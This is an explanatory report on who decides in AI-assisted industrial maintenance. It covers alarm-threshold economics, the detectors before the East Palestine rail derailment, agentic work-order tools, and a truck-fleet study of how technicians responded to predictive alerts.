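# Decision authority and human override in AI-assisted industrial maintenance and safety

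## Predictive maintenance, safety systems and the people who decide

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data and models to estimate when equipment will fail, so that people can repair it beforehand. Refineries, power stations, mines, offshore platforms and large factories apply it mostly to rotating machines such as pumps, compressors and turbines, because wear in them often shows up as vibration or heat well before they break. The software's output is a recommendation, such as to inspect a pump, replace a bearing or shut down a unit. Somebody then has to accept, refuse or postpone the recommendation, and in a large plant it is often unclear whose job that is.

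### When to repair

A plant can wait for a machine to break and then fix it. This is sensible for a cheap part in a machine with a spare beside it, because the plant uses the part for its whole life and spends nothing on monitoring. It is usually a bad choice for a large compressor, because the breakdown may interrupt a production run and damage neighbouring parts.

The traditional alternative is to service the machine at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, make the two usual complaints about this approach, that it can stop a healthy machine unnecessarily and that it can miss an emerging fault. The two IBM researchers worked with records from 11 chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings and plants. On one chiller in 2017, preventive jobs were spread fairly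 evenly through the year while corrective repairs bunched in the summer. The servicing schedule did not follow the faults in this case, though it covers only one machine in one year.

Predictive maintenance schedules work according to the machine's measured condition, but it is not automatically the safer choice. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), which the risk consultancy DNV prepared for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, warns that necessary maintenance may not happen if AI sets the date and the work becomes less frequent than before. A company can also cite its continuous monitoring as a reason to test equipment less often, and a dangerous fault may then stay hidden for longer.

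### One bearing, three numbers

Prediction software produces several kinds of output that people easily confuse. For example, a pump might have a vibration sensor on its bearing housing. In normal operation the vibration averages 2.0 millimetres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but this week it is 3.2 (these figures are invented).

An anomaly score measures how far a reading lies from normal. In its simplest form, it is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, a reading of 3.2 scores (3.2 − 2.0) / 0.3 = 4. That is a large deviation, but the score does not identify the cause, which could be a worn bearing, a loose sensor or a change in the liquid going through the pump.

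Remaining useful life is the estimated time until the part can no longer do its job, and estimating it takes a model of how the damage grows. Suppose the plant counts 7.1 millimetres per second as failure, and the vibration grows by a constant fraction *g* each day. The time left is then

T = ln(7.1 / 3.2) / ln(1 + g)

which comes to about 27 days if the growth is 3% a day, 40 days at 2% and 80 days at 1%. Nobody knows the true rate. If the history of similar bearings gives those three rates chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, the average remaining life is 0.2 × 27 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 80, or about 49 days.

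A failure probability is the chance of failure within a given period, so it has no meaning unless the period is stated. For this bearing, it is 20% within 30 days and 70% within 60. These percentages and the 49 days come from the same three cases. But a manager who sees only "49 days" could easily mistake a planned stop on day 45 for a safe choice, when there is a 70% chance that the bearing will have failed by then. A stop on day 25 would come before failure in all three cases.

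Whether to stop the pump on day 25 depends on information that the vibration data don't contain: whether there is a standby pump, whether the store has a spare bearing, how much the lost output would cost, and who might be standing nearby if the pump broke apart.

The P–F interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure. Staff have to interpret the signal, approve the work, order parts and finish the repair within that time, so if a recommendation goes unread for a week, they have a week less for the remaining steps.

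Large operators now monitor thousands of signals at once. The Norwegian energy company Equinor (2026) uses 24,000 sensors to monitor more than 700 rotating machines, and estimates that this monitoring has created USD 120 million in value since 2020. Most of its industrial AI is what its technology chief, Hege Skryseth, calls "traditional" machine learning on operational data, though employees can also use chatbots and agents. No team of engineers could follow 24,000 raw signals by eye, so software filters them, and the people who configure that software largely decide which readings engineers see.

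### Control, protection and advice

The advisory software for a pump is separate from the control system that runs it, and neither should be responsible for stopping the pump in an emergency. Advisory software analyses data and recommends actions, such as replacing a bearing, and a person then decides what to do. The control system runs the process within settings that people have chosen, for instance by adjusting the pump's speed or a valve to hold the flow steady. Emergency stops are the job of a safety function, an automatic protection that brings equipment to a safe state without waiting for a human decision. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, for example, the safety function trips the pump (shuts it down at once).

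Control systems and safety functions belong to operational technology, the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment. Markussen and colleagues use separate categories for planning systems and condition monitoring, but this section groups both with advice because they normally inform people's decisions.

In the arrangement that the DNV authors describe, safety functions take priority over control. An automatic safety function uses its own sensors and can shut down the process whatever the control system is doing. Standards such as IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 set strict requirements for how companies design and verify these functions, while advisory systems have few established standards. This difference largely explains why the authors expect AI soon in advisory uses such as predictive maintenance, later in control, and not in the near future in safety functions, where the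 burden of proof is so heavy.

Advice can still hurt people. A trip responds only to the quantities its sensors measure. If the pump trips on pressure alone, a bearing can deteriorate badly while the pressure stays normal, and protection then depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. There may also be no alarm when an AI model encounters a situation outside its training. Markussen and colleagues also observe that companies increasingly base decisions on software that analyses large amounts of data, so systems once considered merely advisory have become more critical.

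### From signal to repair

The control-room operator runs the process from a set of screens and is usually the person who can stop the pump fastest. The maintenance technician works on the machine itself and may know things about it that no sensor records. A reliability engineer studies why machines fail, judges what the software produces, and argues for or against maintenance work. The plant manager is responsible for output, cost and safety together, which is difficult when they conflict.

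Other parties may never visit the site. Analysts in a remote monitoring centre follow machines at many plants. The equipment maker knows the design best and may send its own warnings. If a contractor employs the technicians, a contract governs what they can do without further approval.

Between the vibration in the bearing and a finished repair there is a chain of six links, and each can have a different owner. For the pump, the chain might look like this:

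| Link | What happens | Who might own it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The sensor records 3.2 millimetres per second | Equipment maker, which maintains the sensor |
| Interpretation | An analyst concludes that the bearing is worn and the sensor is sound | Remote monitoring centre |
| Recommendation | Replace the bearing within three weeks | Reliability engineer |
| Decision | Stop the pump on day 20, or keep it running | Plant manager, or the operator if danger is immediate |
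| Work | Technicians replace the bearing | Contractor |
| Check | Someone confirms that vibration is back to normal and records the state of the old bearing | Reliability engineer, or nobody |

The warning can be an alert or an alarm. An alert goes to an analyst or engineer, who judges whether anyone must act. An alarm goes to the people running the equipment and requires a set response. A reading of 3.2 on this pump would normally trigger an alert, and the people in the control room might never hear of it.

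A decision right is the recognised power of a named role to make a particular decision. The owner of a recommendation is the role that must decide on it and answer for the result. Ownership can be lost at the handover. For example, a monitoring centre may report a problem with a pump and consider the matter passed on, while the plant files the message as useful information. Both believe they have done their job, and the pump keeps running without anyone having decided whether it should.

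Zhou and Patel list warnings from equipment makers, anomalies from statistical models, work requests from site engineers and repairs by technicians as separate streams of data, which somebody has to connect. The work orders in their study, which describe each maintenance job, were hard to use even by themselves because people had written them by hand in free text, often in jargon and sometimes incompletely. The researchers had to create 137 standard failure and maintenance codes before they could analyse the work orders properly. Poor records weaken the final check in particular, because nobody can later tell whether the recommendation was right unless someone wrote down what the technician found inside the old bearing.

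### Override, deferral, bypass and escalation

An override is a person's decision to set aside a recommendation or an automated action. For example, an engineer overrides a recommendation if she closes it after finding that a pump's sensor has worked loose, and an operator overrides an automatic slowdown if he cancels it.

A deferral is a decision to keep equipment running past the date by which work on it was recommended or due. A manager who defers may agree that a pump's bearing is failing but want to keep the pump running until the next planned stop. Three deferrals in a row still leave the old bearing in place, just as an override would, even though nobody has judged the recommendation to be wrong.

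A bypass is the temporary disabling of a safety function, such as switching off the pump's trip during a test. People in industry often call this an override too, which is unfortunate because the consequences are so different. The trip still works if an engineer wrongly overrides the advice about the bearing, but not during a bypass. Markussen and colleagues count manual override among the barriers that can stop a bad AI output from causing an accident, but they don't consider it an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

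Any worker may also have stop-work authority, the right to halt a job or process they believe is unsafe. They can use it without a recommendation from software.

Escalation means passing a matter to another role if it is not decided within a stated time. For example, if the reliability engineer has not ruled on the bearing within two days, the question goes to the plant manager. The default action is what happens if nobody decides before the limit. If a plant has never chosen a default, the default for a running pump is usually to keep running.

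### From dashboards to agents

A dashboard displays the anomaly score, and whoever is looking at it does the rest. An AI agent can also write the work order. The term now refers to a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps and operates other software to do so.

AI maintenance tools vary widely in how much they do without a person. An engineer using Zhou and Patel's agent types a request about a machine and a period, and the model generates and runs code on the maintenance records. It can return a list of recommended work orders, which the engineer can ignore. SAP's *Maintenance Planner Agent* suggests schedule changes to a human planner. In IBM's maintenance software, Maximo, a user can change a work order's status or create a follow-up order with a plain-language command. The agent in Oracle's *AI Agent* documentation creates and updates orders from data the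 user provides. In all four, a person still has to act on the suggestion or give the command.

An arrangement between two suppliers, Augury and MaintainX, removes that step. According to Automation World's *Augury and MaintainX Integrate Technologies for Maintenance Workflows* (2026), when Augury's monitoring detects an anomaly, MaintainX's software automatically creates a work order with recommended actions and supporting data. The repair's outcome then goes back to Augury to improve its model, which at least addresses the neglected final check. Augury also claims that the loop can bring unexpected downtime to zero, which is best treated as advertising.

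Other designs take on more of the planner's work. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, describes agents that draw up maintenance schedules and coordinate spare parts and crews. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee of the software company SAP let a language model decide how urgent each incoming event was and whether it belonged to a task already under way. This cut the waiting time of high-priority events by 14 to 75% in a simulation with mock agents, which the researchers say does not establish readiness for production. Still, planners and engineers have traditionally decided which jobs are most urgent.

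A work order commits technicians' hours and spare parts and may take a machine out of service, even though it doesn't operate equipment itself, so it matters whether the agent's order is a draft or an instruction. If nobody reviews the order before release, the recommendation becomes the decision, and it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises companies to begin with drafts and to keep the evidence, unresolved constraints and approval status visible until a job is released. He also distinguishes technical suitability from operational feasibility, since a new bearing may be the right repair but impossible to install this week. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly reserves fully automated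 maintenance reports for repetitive, well-understood faults such as broken cables and failed sensors, and allows them only after field tests in which analysts check the proposed reports.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on digital twins, which are computer models of physical systems, kept up to date with sensor data. It treats the division of authority among operators, agents and automation as an open research problem, because requiring a person to approve everything slows the system down, while unrestricted execution is inappropriate when the model's validity is in doubt. The review finds that the conditions for acting are generally predefined in current systems. For the pump, an engineer may have made that decision years earlier, when choosing the vibration level at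 which the software responds.

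## How alarm thresholds settle decisions in advance

An engineer who sets the alert level on a pump decides how likely a failure must be before the plant responds. Nobody is alerted to a reading below that level, so nobody decides whether to act on it. The right level depends on the cost of acting, the loss that acting would avoid, and how common failures are.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a pump has a probability *p* of failing in the coming week if nobody touches it. An inspection costs *C*, whether or not it finds anything. If the pump really is about to fail, the inspection avoids a loss of *L*. Inspecting therefore costs *C* for certain, while waiting costs *p* × *L* on average, and inspecting is cheaper when

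p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

The plant should act when the probability of failure exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. If an inspection costs $20,000 and a failure costs $2 million, the threshold is 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1%. Above that threshold, the plant should inspect even though almost 99 in 100 such inspections may find a healthy pump.

Now suppose the maintenance department sets the threshold for the same pump and inspection, and its budget covers repairs but not lost production. It counts only the $200,000 repair bill, so its threshold is 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%. Because it leaves out $1.8 million of lost output, damage to neighbouring equipment and harm to people, it acts only when a failure is ten times as likely.

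The loss avoided is usually a little smaller than the loss from a failure, because an inspection may miss the fault and a fault found early still has to be repaired. If inspections find four out of five faults and a planned repair costs $100,000, the avoided loss is 0.8 × $1.9 million, or $1.52 million, and the threshold rises from 1% to 1.3%. This change is much smaller than the jump from 1% to 10%, so a plant gains more from agreeing on which losses to count than from refining its estimate of each one.

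Some people object to putting a price on an injury. Plant managers can set a maximum acceptable risk instead, but if they choose an alarm level that leaves some failures undetected, they still accept some chance of harm.

### Why most alerts are false

The formula requires a probability of failure, which an alert alone doesn't provide. Calculating that probability from an alert requires the base rate, which is how often the plant's machines fail overall.

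Take a fleet in which one machine fails per 1,000 machine-weeks. The software detects 90% of coming failures, and it also raises a false alert in 2% of the weeks when a machine is healthy. Both figures sound respectable. Over 100,000 machine-weeks there will be 100 failures, of which the software catches 90. But there will also be 99,900 healthy weeks, and 2% of those is 1,998 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

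90 / (90 + 1,998) = 4.3%

An alert raises the probability of a fault from the base rate of 0.1% to 4.3%, a more than 40-fold increase. A technician who responds to these alerts will still find nothing wrong about 22 times for every fault, and she may reasonably conclude that the software is poor. The 4.3% is above the 1% threshold and below the 10% one. With the same software and evidence, a plant that counts the full $2 million should therefore inspect after every alert, while a plant that counts only the repair bill should ignore them all.

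An engineer who is tired of false alerts can raise the alert level. Suppose healthy pumps in this fleet vibrate at 2.0 millimetres per second on average and pumps about to fail at 3.0, and both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. An alert level of 2.62 then gives the 90% detection rate and 2% false-alert rate above. The table compares it with a level of 2.9, again over 100,000 machine-weeks, with a $20,000 inspection after every alert.

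| | Alert at 2.62 mm/s | Alert at 2.9 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,088 | 198 |
| Share that are real | 4.3% | 32% |
| Failures with no alert | 10 | 37 |
| Net saving if a failure costs $2 million | $138 million | $122 million |
| Net saving if a failure costs $200,000 | −$24 million | $9 million |

The higher threshold looks much better to the people who answer the alerts, because a third of the alerts are now real. It is also the right choice if a failure costs only $200,000. But if a failure costs $2 million, raising the threshold loses $16 million, because 27 more machines break without warning.

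The best alarm level is the reading at which the chance of failure equals *C* / *L*. On these assumptions, it is about 2.71 millimetres per second for the $2 million loss and 2.92 for the $200,000 loss. Somebody who opens the software's settings years later will see only one of those numbers. She will not see that the difference of 0.2 millimetres per second comes from counting or omitting $1.8 million per failure, or who decided to omit it.

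### The detectors before East Palestine

Norfolk Southern, a freight railroad, had to make the same kind of choice about wheel bearing temperatures. On 3 February 2023, one of its trains, with 149 cars, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a bearing on the 23rd car overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three tank cars broke open and their contents caught fire. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days, and officials later decided to burn the contents of five more tank cars.

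The monitoring on this line used fixed temperature limits and simple trend rules, with no machine learning. A company using a machine-learning model that produces a failure probability must likewise decide which number should reach which person and what that person must do.

A hot bearing detector is an infrared sensor beside the track. It measures each bearing as the train passes and compares it with the temperature of the surrounding air. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), the work of the US rail safety regulator, a sound bearing typically runs 20 to 25°F above the air. Norfolk Southern had five rules for hotter ones:

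| Reading | Who received the warning | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F above the air | Train crew by radio, and the help desk | Remove the car from the train |
| Between 170 and 200°F above | Help desk | Stop and inspect |
| At least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Help desk | Stop and inspect |
| Rising trend over several detectors | Help desk | Inspect; talk to the crew and email the operations centre |
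| Single sharp rise | Help desk | Monitor; talk to the crew and email the operations centre |

In this report's terms, the first is an alarm and the other four are alerts. The table's list of recipients comes from the railroad regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a different account of who received the warnings between 170 and 200°F. The responses in the first three rows are from the NTSB's preliminary findings, as quoted in *The 65-Degree Question*, a commentary by Keppen, a retired official of the locomotive engineers' union.

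One analyst, working from home, staffed the help desk and watched the alerts for the whole Norfolk Southern network. He could decide what to do about an alert, but the train crew would not know about it unless he or someone he had told contacted them.

The train passed 11 detectors in the last 120 miles or so before the derailment. The Federal Railroad Administration lists what each one recorded for the bearing that failed:

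| Time | Place | Train speed (mph) | °F above the air | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 pm | LaCarne | 44 | 44 | None |
| 3:19 pm | Sandusky | 44 | 41 | None |
| 3:44 pm | Vermilion | 43 | 40 | None |
| 4:16 pm | Olmsted Falls | 26 | 43 | None |
| 5:14 pm | Cleveland | 20 | 25 | None |
| 5:54 pm | Cleveland | 19 | 21 | None |
| 6:38 pm | Twinsburg | 34 | 27 | None |
| 7:13 pm | Rootstown | 30 | 43 | None |
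| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 32 | 38 | None |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 32 | 103 | Alert to the help desk |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 44 | 253 | Alarm to the crew |

(The NTSB puts the Sebring reading ten minutes earlier, at 7:37.)

Nobody could sensibly have stopped the train at Sebring for a reading of 38°F. The readings of 40 to 44°F in the first few rows are well above the normal range and may suggest a failing bearing, but the readings then fell to 21°F as the train moved slowly through Cleveland, and a train of this length has roughly 1,200 bearings.

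In Salem, a security camera on a nearby building filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as the train went by. The railroad had no access to the footage before the derailment, so it had only the detector's reading of 103°F above the air temperature, far below the 170°F threshold. The rule comparing the two ends of the axle could not have applied either, because a bearing 103°F above the air temperature can hardly be 115°F hotter than its partner. The bearing had warmed by 65°F since Sebring, about ten miles back, so it triggered only the rule on sharp rises.

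That rule sent an alert to the analyst, who was dealing with alarms from three other trains and did not notice it. A better-staffed desk might well have seen the alert, but the analyst told NTSB investigators that, had he seen it, he would only have kept monitoring the train. As the regulator describes it, the procedure also called for him to talk to the crew, but it set no deadline for this and did not require anyone to stop the train. When the railroad wrote the rule, it decided that one sharp rise was not enough for an inspection.

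The Federal Railroad Administration similarly concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing in time if the railroad had required a stop after this type of alert. It listed the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing causes.

By the time the train reached East Palestine, very little was left to decide. The detector recorded the alarm condition at 8:52:45, and the crew heard the radio message 34 seconds later. The engineer was already braking for a red signal ahead. The train derailed about a minute after the message.

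### When waiting for another reading makes sense

"Monitor" is a reasonable response to an uncertain alert if another reading will arrive while there is still time to act on it. The break-even formula can include this. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty machine fails before the next reading allows anyone to intervene, and suppose that the next reading will settle whether the fault is real. Someone who waits then loses *L* with probability *p* × *q*, and pays for an inspection later with probability *p* × (1 − *q*). Acting at once is cheaper when

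p > C / (q × L + (1 − q) × C)

If an inspection costs $20,000 and a failure costs $2 million, a 10% chance of failure before the next reading puts the threshold at about 9%. At a 50% chance the threshold drops to 2%, and if the next reading will certainly come too late, it returns to the original 1%. A plant whose sensor reports every minute can therefore watch a doubtful pump for a while. The detector after Salem was about 19 miles down the line, and the train took 39 minutes to reach it. Whoever decided that an analyst should monitor after one sharp rise was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a bearing would last until the next detector.

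The temperature reading was also a problem. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributes the late warning to a combination of the spacing between detectors, the railroad's procedures and the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing. Fortune (2024) reported the investigators' view that the Salem detector had not got an accurate temperature. The regulator found that the detectors were calibrated on schedule and worked as intended. Both findings can be true because an infrared sensor can correctly measure the surface in front of it while the inside of the bearing is much hotter.

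A company that sets its limit from the temperature at which bearings fail will therefore set it too high, unless it allows for the temperature difference between the surface and the inside. The same mistake is easy to make with a predictive model. If a model's estimates tend to be half the true chance of failure, such as 5% for machines that really have a 10% chance, an engineer who sets the alert at 10% has in effect set it at about 20%.

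### Who chose the temperatures

The Federal Railroad Administration did not regulate trackside detectors at the time, so each railroad could choose its own alarm temperatures and instructions to crews. The thresholds that the NTSB surveyed at six large freight railroads therefore reflected each company's own judgment about when a train should stop. A bearing could fall under a different rule when it crossed from one company's track to another's, even though its chance of failing had not changed.

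The railroad industry did have a shared definition of an overheated bearing, but it came from billing. Railroads constantly haul cars they don't own. If a railroad replaces a bearing on one of these cars, it wants the owner to pay, and the owner wants proof that the bearing needed replacing. Both can use the shared definition to settle whether it did.

A temperature threshold chosen for billing would be a poor guide to stopping trains, even if it worked perfectly for billing. A billing mistake means somebody pays for a bearing that still had some life in it, and a fairly high threshold protects owners from that. When a train is moving, missing a failing bearing can cause a derailment. The formula gives different thresholds for these two decisions, and there is no reason to expect the billing threshold to be close to the right one for safety.

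The limits also depend on whose losses the railroad counts. It pays for every stop, in delays and crew time, and it pays for part of a derailment, through lawsuits and damage to its own equipment. But the people who had to leave East Palestine also carried part of the cost, at least until compensation reached them, and they had no say in the limits. This resembles the maintenance department that counted only its repair bill. Under the formula, a company that expects to pay only part of the damage will tolerate a higher chance of it.

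### The case against needless stops

The railroads have a serious argument that even a very low error rate would cause many needless stops, because they take so many readings. Norfolk Southern's headquarters received 2.2 billion bearing temperature readings in 2022, according to figures that the magazine Railway Age obtained and printed with Keppen's commentary. A new rule that wrongly required a stop for one reading in a million would add 2,200 stops a year. The railroad made 1,494 bearing-related stops that year, or about four a day.

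A train stopped by an alarm delays others and may block road crossings, and someone has to walk beside it, possibly at night, to find the suspect bearing. The East Palestine train was 9,309 feet long, about a mile and three-quarters. If most of these inspections find nothing wrong with the bearing, the railroad is taking small risks every day to avoid a rare large one.

Keppen asks whether a rise like the 65°F between Sebring and Salem should be enough to stop a train. In hindsight it should have been, but the accident alone can't show whether that would be a good rule, because any rule written to fit an accident will catch it. To find out, the railroad would have to apply the rule to a year's readings and count how many other trains it would have stopped, and how many of those had a bad bearing.

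The 2022 figures allow a rough version of that test, because Norfolk Southern was already stopping some trains on the strength of trends alone:

| | Detector alarm | Trend analysis at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Trains stopped | 618 | 876 |
| Cars removed from the train | 84 | 158 |
| Share of stops that led to a removal | 14% | 18% |

The help desk stopped more trains than the alarms did, and it stopped them before any alarm went off. Its stops also led to the removal of a car slightly more often than alarm stops did. On this evidence, acting on weaker signals didn't make the stops less reliable. Railway Age also lists 308 inspections that found no problem. These apparently followed trend stops and would account for about a third of them. Such inspections need not be wasteful, since in the pump example alerts were worth answering even with 22 false ones for every real one.

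Removing a car doesn't always prevent a derailment, though, since many of those bearings might have lasted the journey. The argument depends most on the share of removed bearings that would otherwise have derailed a train, which the magazine's figures don't include. Suppose a stop costs $10,000 and that share is one in 100 for bearings removed after a trend stop (both figures are invented). The chance that a given trend stop prevents a derailment is then 18% × 1%, or 0.18%, and the stops pay for themselves if an average derailment costs more than about $5.6 million. If the true share is one in 1,000, the break-even cost rises to about $56 million. A railroad and its critics could agree on every temperature reading and still disagree about where to put the limit, because they have different guesses about that share.

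Railway Age's editor, William Vantuono, drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same data. He divided the 242 cars removed for hot bearings by the 2.2 billion readings and put the odds of a derailment like this one at one in a million. The division actually gives about one in nine million. More importantly, it measures how often the railroad found a hot bearing, not how often it missed one. A railroad that raised its limits and removed fewer cars would look safer by this measure.

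### What changed by 2026

Companies were the first to act after the derailment. According to Fortune, the six railroads adopted a common rule to stop trains for any bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature, and agreed to space their detectors 15 miles apart on average. This removed the differences between companies, but it would probably not have prevented the East Palestine derailment. The reading at Salem was 103°F, so the train would have kept going. An average of 15 miles also allows a gap of 19, and Norfolk Southern's detectors were already 14 miles apart on average in 2022.

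Norfolk Southern went further and tightened its alert thresholds, as the magazine Trains reported, and changed how it handles the alerts. These changes come closer to addressing the problem, which was the instruction for responding to a bearing that was moderately hot and warming fast.

The federal response has been mostly advice and unfinished legislation. Soon after the derailment, the railroad regulator issued a safety advisory recommending that companies review their inspection thresholds and consider using trends across detectors in real time, but the advisory was not binding. The agency also urged Congress to give it authority over trackside detectors, and an advisory committee began reviewing industry practice.

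In February 2026, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Railway Safety Act of 2026. It would require hot bearing detectors every 15 miles on average, instead of the current 25, according to *US Senators revive rail safety bill after toxic derailment* (2026). The rule alone would change little for a railroad that already averages 14 miles between detectors.

The House of Representatives came closest to acting. In May, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to attach a version of the rail safety act to a $580 billion transport bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, opposed the addition and said it would cost Americans billions, though he objected specifically to a requirement for two-person crews. The amendment, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026), has a section on defect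 detection systems. It also orders a study of the 20 road crossings that trains block most often, so its supporters evidently knew that stopped trains cause problems too.

The railroads objected to more than the price. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, Ian Jefferies, who heads the Association of American Railroads, attributes the industry's safety gains to private investment and data, "not static federal mandates". He also says that 2025 was the safest year in freight rail's history on several measures, though an industry-wide fall in derailments doesn't show that any particular alarm limit is right. His objection to static mandates has some merit for alarm limits, because the right limit depends on the sensors' accuracy and spacing, and a temperature written into law could soon be out of date. A regulator could avoid that problem by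 requiring each railroad to justify its limit with records of the stops it caused and the failures it missed.

The legislation then stalled. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in July, in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment and public works committee, was leaning against adding the rail safety measure to any extension of the existing transport law. The full House never voted on its bill. The existing law was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Land Line (2026), in *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, expected Congress to pass another extension and leave the negotiations to the next Congress, which might start afresh in January 2027.

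In an August notice on brake standards, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) described a broader review of its regulations meant to cut unnecessary burdens without compromising safety. For now, the railroads still largely decide among themselves the temperature at which a crew must stop its train.

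## How technicians respond to predictive recommendations

An alert threshold determines who hears about a possible fault, but in most plants the technician who receives the alert can choose not to act on it. Some of the most detailed evidence on how skilled workers make that choice comes from an American truck fleet.

### Alerts in a truck fleet

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied several hundred technicians who maintain the heavy trucks of a consumer-goods company. A typical technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. Each day, a truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes, which are automatic warnings from its on-board computer. Technicians say a very large share of the codes are false.

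In March 2020, the company bought a machine-learning tool, which the two economists call PredictFix, that issues an alert when an engine component looks likely to fail. It uses only measurements and codes that technicians could already see, and it does not factor in repair costs. Fleet managers labelled each type of alert as high or medium severity. The study compares about 700 trucks in two periods, from September 2019 to March 2020 and from March 2021 to November 2022.

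High-severity alerts were informative, but most were false. They preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks without one. An engine broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks, so 10,000 truck-weeks would contain about 150 breakdowns, 32 of them preceded by an alert. There would also be about 227 false alerts, which means that roughly one alert in eight would be followed by a breakdown.

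To measure how technicians responded to PredictFix's alerts, Harris and Yellen compared how they treated the same warning signs before and after they had the tool. They trained a model to imitate PredictFix and ran it on the older data to find when the tool would have issued a high-severity alert. In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the engine than in the week before. Once they had the tool, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18.0-point difference is the response to the alert itself, and it is large compared with the 10.5% chance of a repair in any given week. For medium-severity alerts, the difference was only about 5 points.

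Technicians repaired the engine in only 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert. They may have overridden some of the other alerts and not noticed others, but the repair records look the same in both cases.

### Why the fleet's totals did not move

A useful tool should reduce breakdowns, repairs or both, but the fleet's raw figures show no clear drop in either. Technicians repaired engines in 10.8% of truck-weeks before the tool was introduced and about 10.5% afterward. Breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant.

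Harris and Yellen attribute this to the pandemic, which made repairs more expensive at about the same time. The average work order cost $128 more than before, an increase of about a fifth, and workshops had 12% more open work orders per truck. Parts also became harder to get. A fleet facing higher repair costs should accept a higher risk of breakdown, which could hide the benefit of better predictions.

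A technician's decision doesn't reveal her reasons. If she leaves a truck alone after an alert, she may think a breakdown is unlikely, or she may expect one but find the repair too expensive this week. Harris and Yellen used a model to separate the two explanations. In the model, a technician applies the break-even rule for alarm thresholds to her own estimate of the breakdown risk, with an extra term for the repair's effect on later weeks. Sensor readings bear on the risk, while a crowded workshop only makes a repair more costly. They could therefore estimate technicians' beliefs from how repairs varied with the readings, and costs from how repairs varied with the workload.

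They then compared these beliefs with the actual breakdowns, using the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the technician thought a random truck-week that ended in a breakdown was riskier than a random one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

To estimate the monetary value of better predictions, the economists also simulated 500,000 truck-years with each set of beliefs, keeping costs at their levels before the tool arrived. The last column of the table is a machine-learning benchmark that uses all the recorded data.

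| | Technicians without the tool | Technicians with the tool | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Truck-weeks with a wrong decision | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% by definition |
| Yearly cost per truck above the benchmark | $283 | $43 | $0 |

Assuming a breakdown costs $5,000, the tool therefore saved $240 per truck per year, or 85% of what better decisions could have saved. At $10,000, which the company also considered reasonable, the saving doubles to $480. For 700 trucks, the lower figure is about $170,000 a year, before paying for the software.

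All of the savings came from repairs that technicians no longer made. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. The company had bought PredictFix to catch trucks that were about to fail, but it apparently helped mainly by reassuring technicians about the others. Without it, they overestimated the risk of failure by ten percentage points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks, and sometimes paid for an expensive repair on a sound engine.

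In an appendix, Harris and Yellen raise another possible reason for the drop in repairs. A technician who fears blame for a breakdown may repair too much. If a truck breaks down when the software issued no alert, she is less open to criticism, so she can more safely leave it alone. Part of the saving would then come from a change in who gets the blame, even if she understood the engine no better than before.

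The $240 is a model's estimate, and the raw totals don't confirm it. Every truck in the later period had the tool, so the improvement in judgment might also be partly due to another year or two of practice. In support of the model, the estimated beliefs predicted real breakdowns fairly well, even though the economists had used the breakdown records only to set the average level of risk.

The result has also been fairly stable across versions of the study. In his 2023 thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, Harris reported that the tool closed 79% of the cost gap, again entirely through fewer repairs. As of July, Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper, now titled *Human Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*.

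PredictFix issued alerts and left the choice of action to the technician, while newer systems also recommend actions. The system in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) turns detected faults into structured maintenance plans. In an example from *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), a user asks whether to open a work order for a machine or keep monitoring it. The system recommends opening one now because the estimated probability of failure is close to 1, above the 0.50 threshold. It also lists valves and filters to check.

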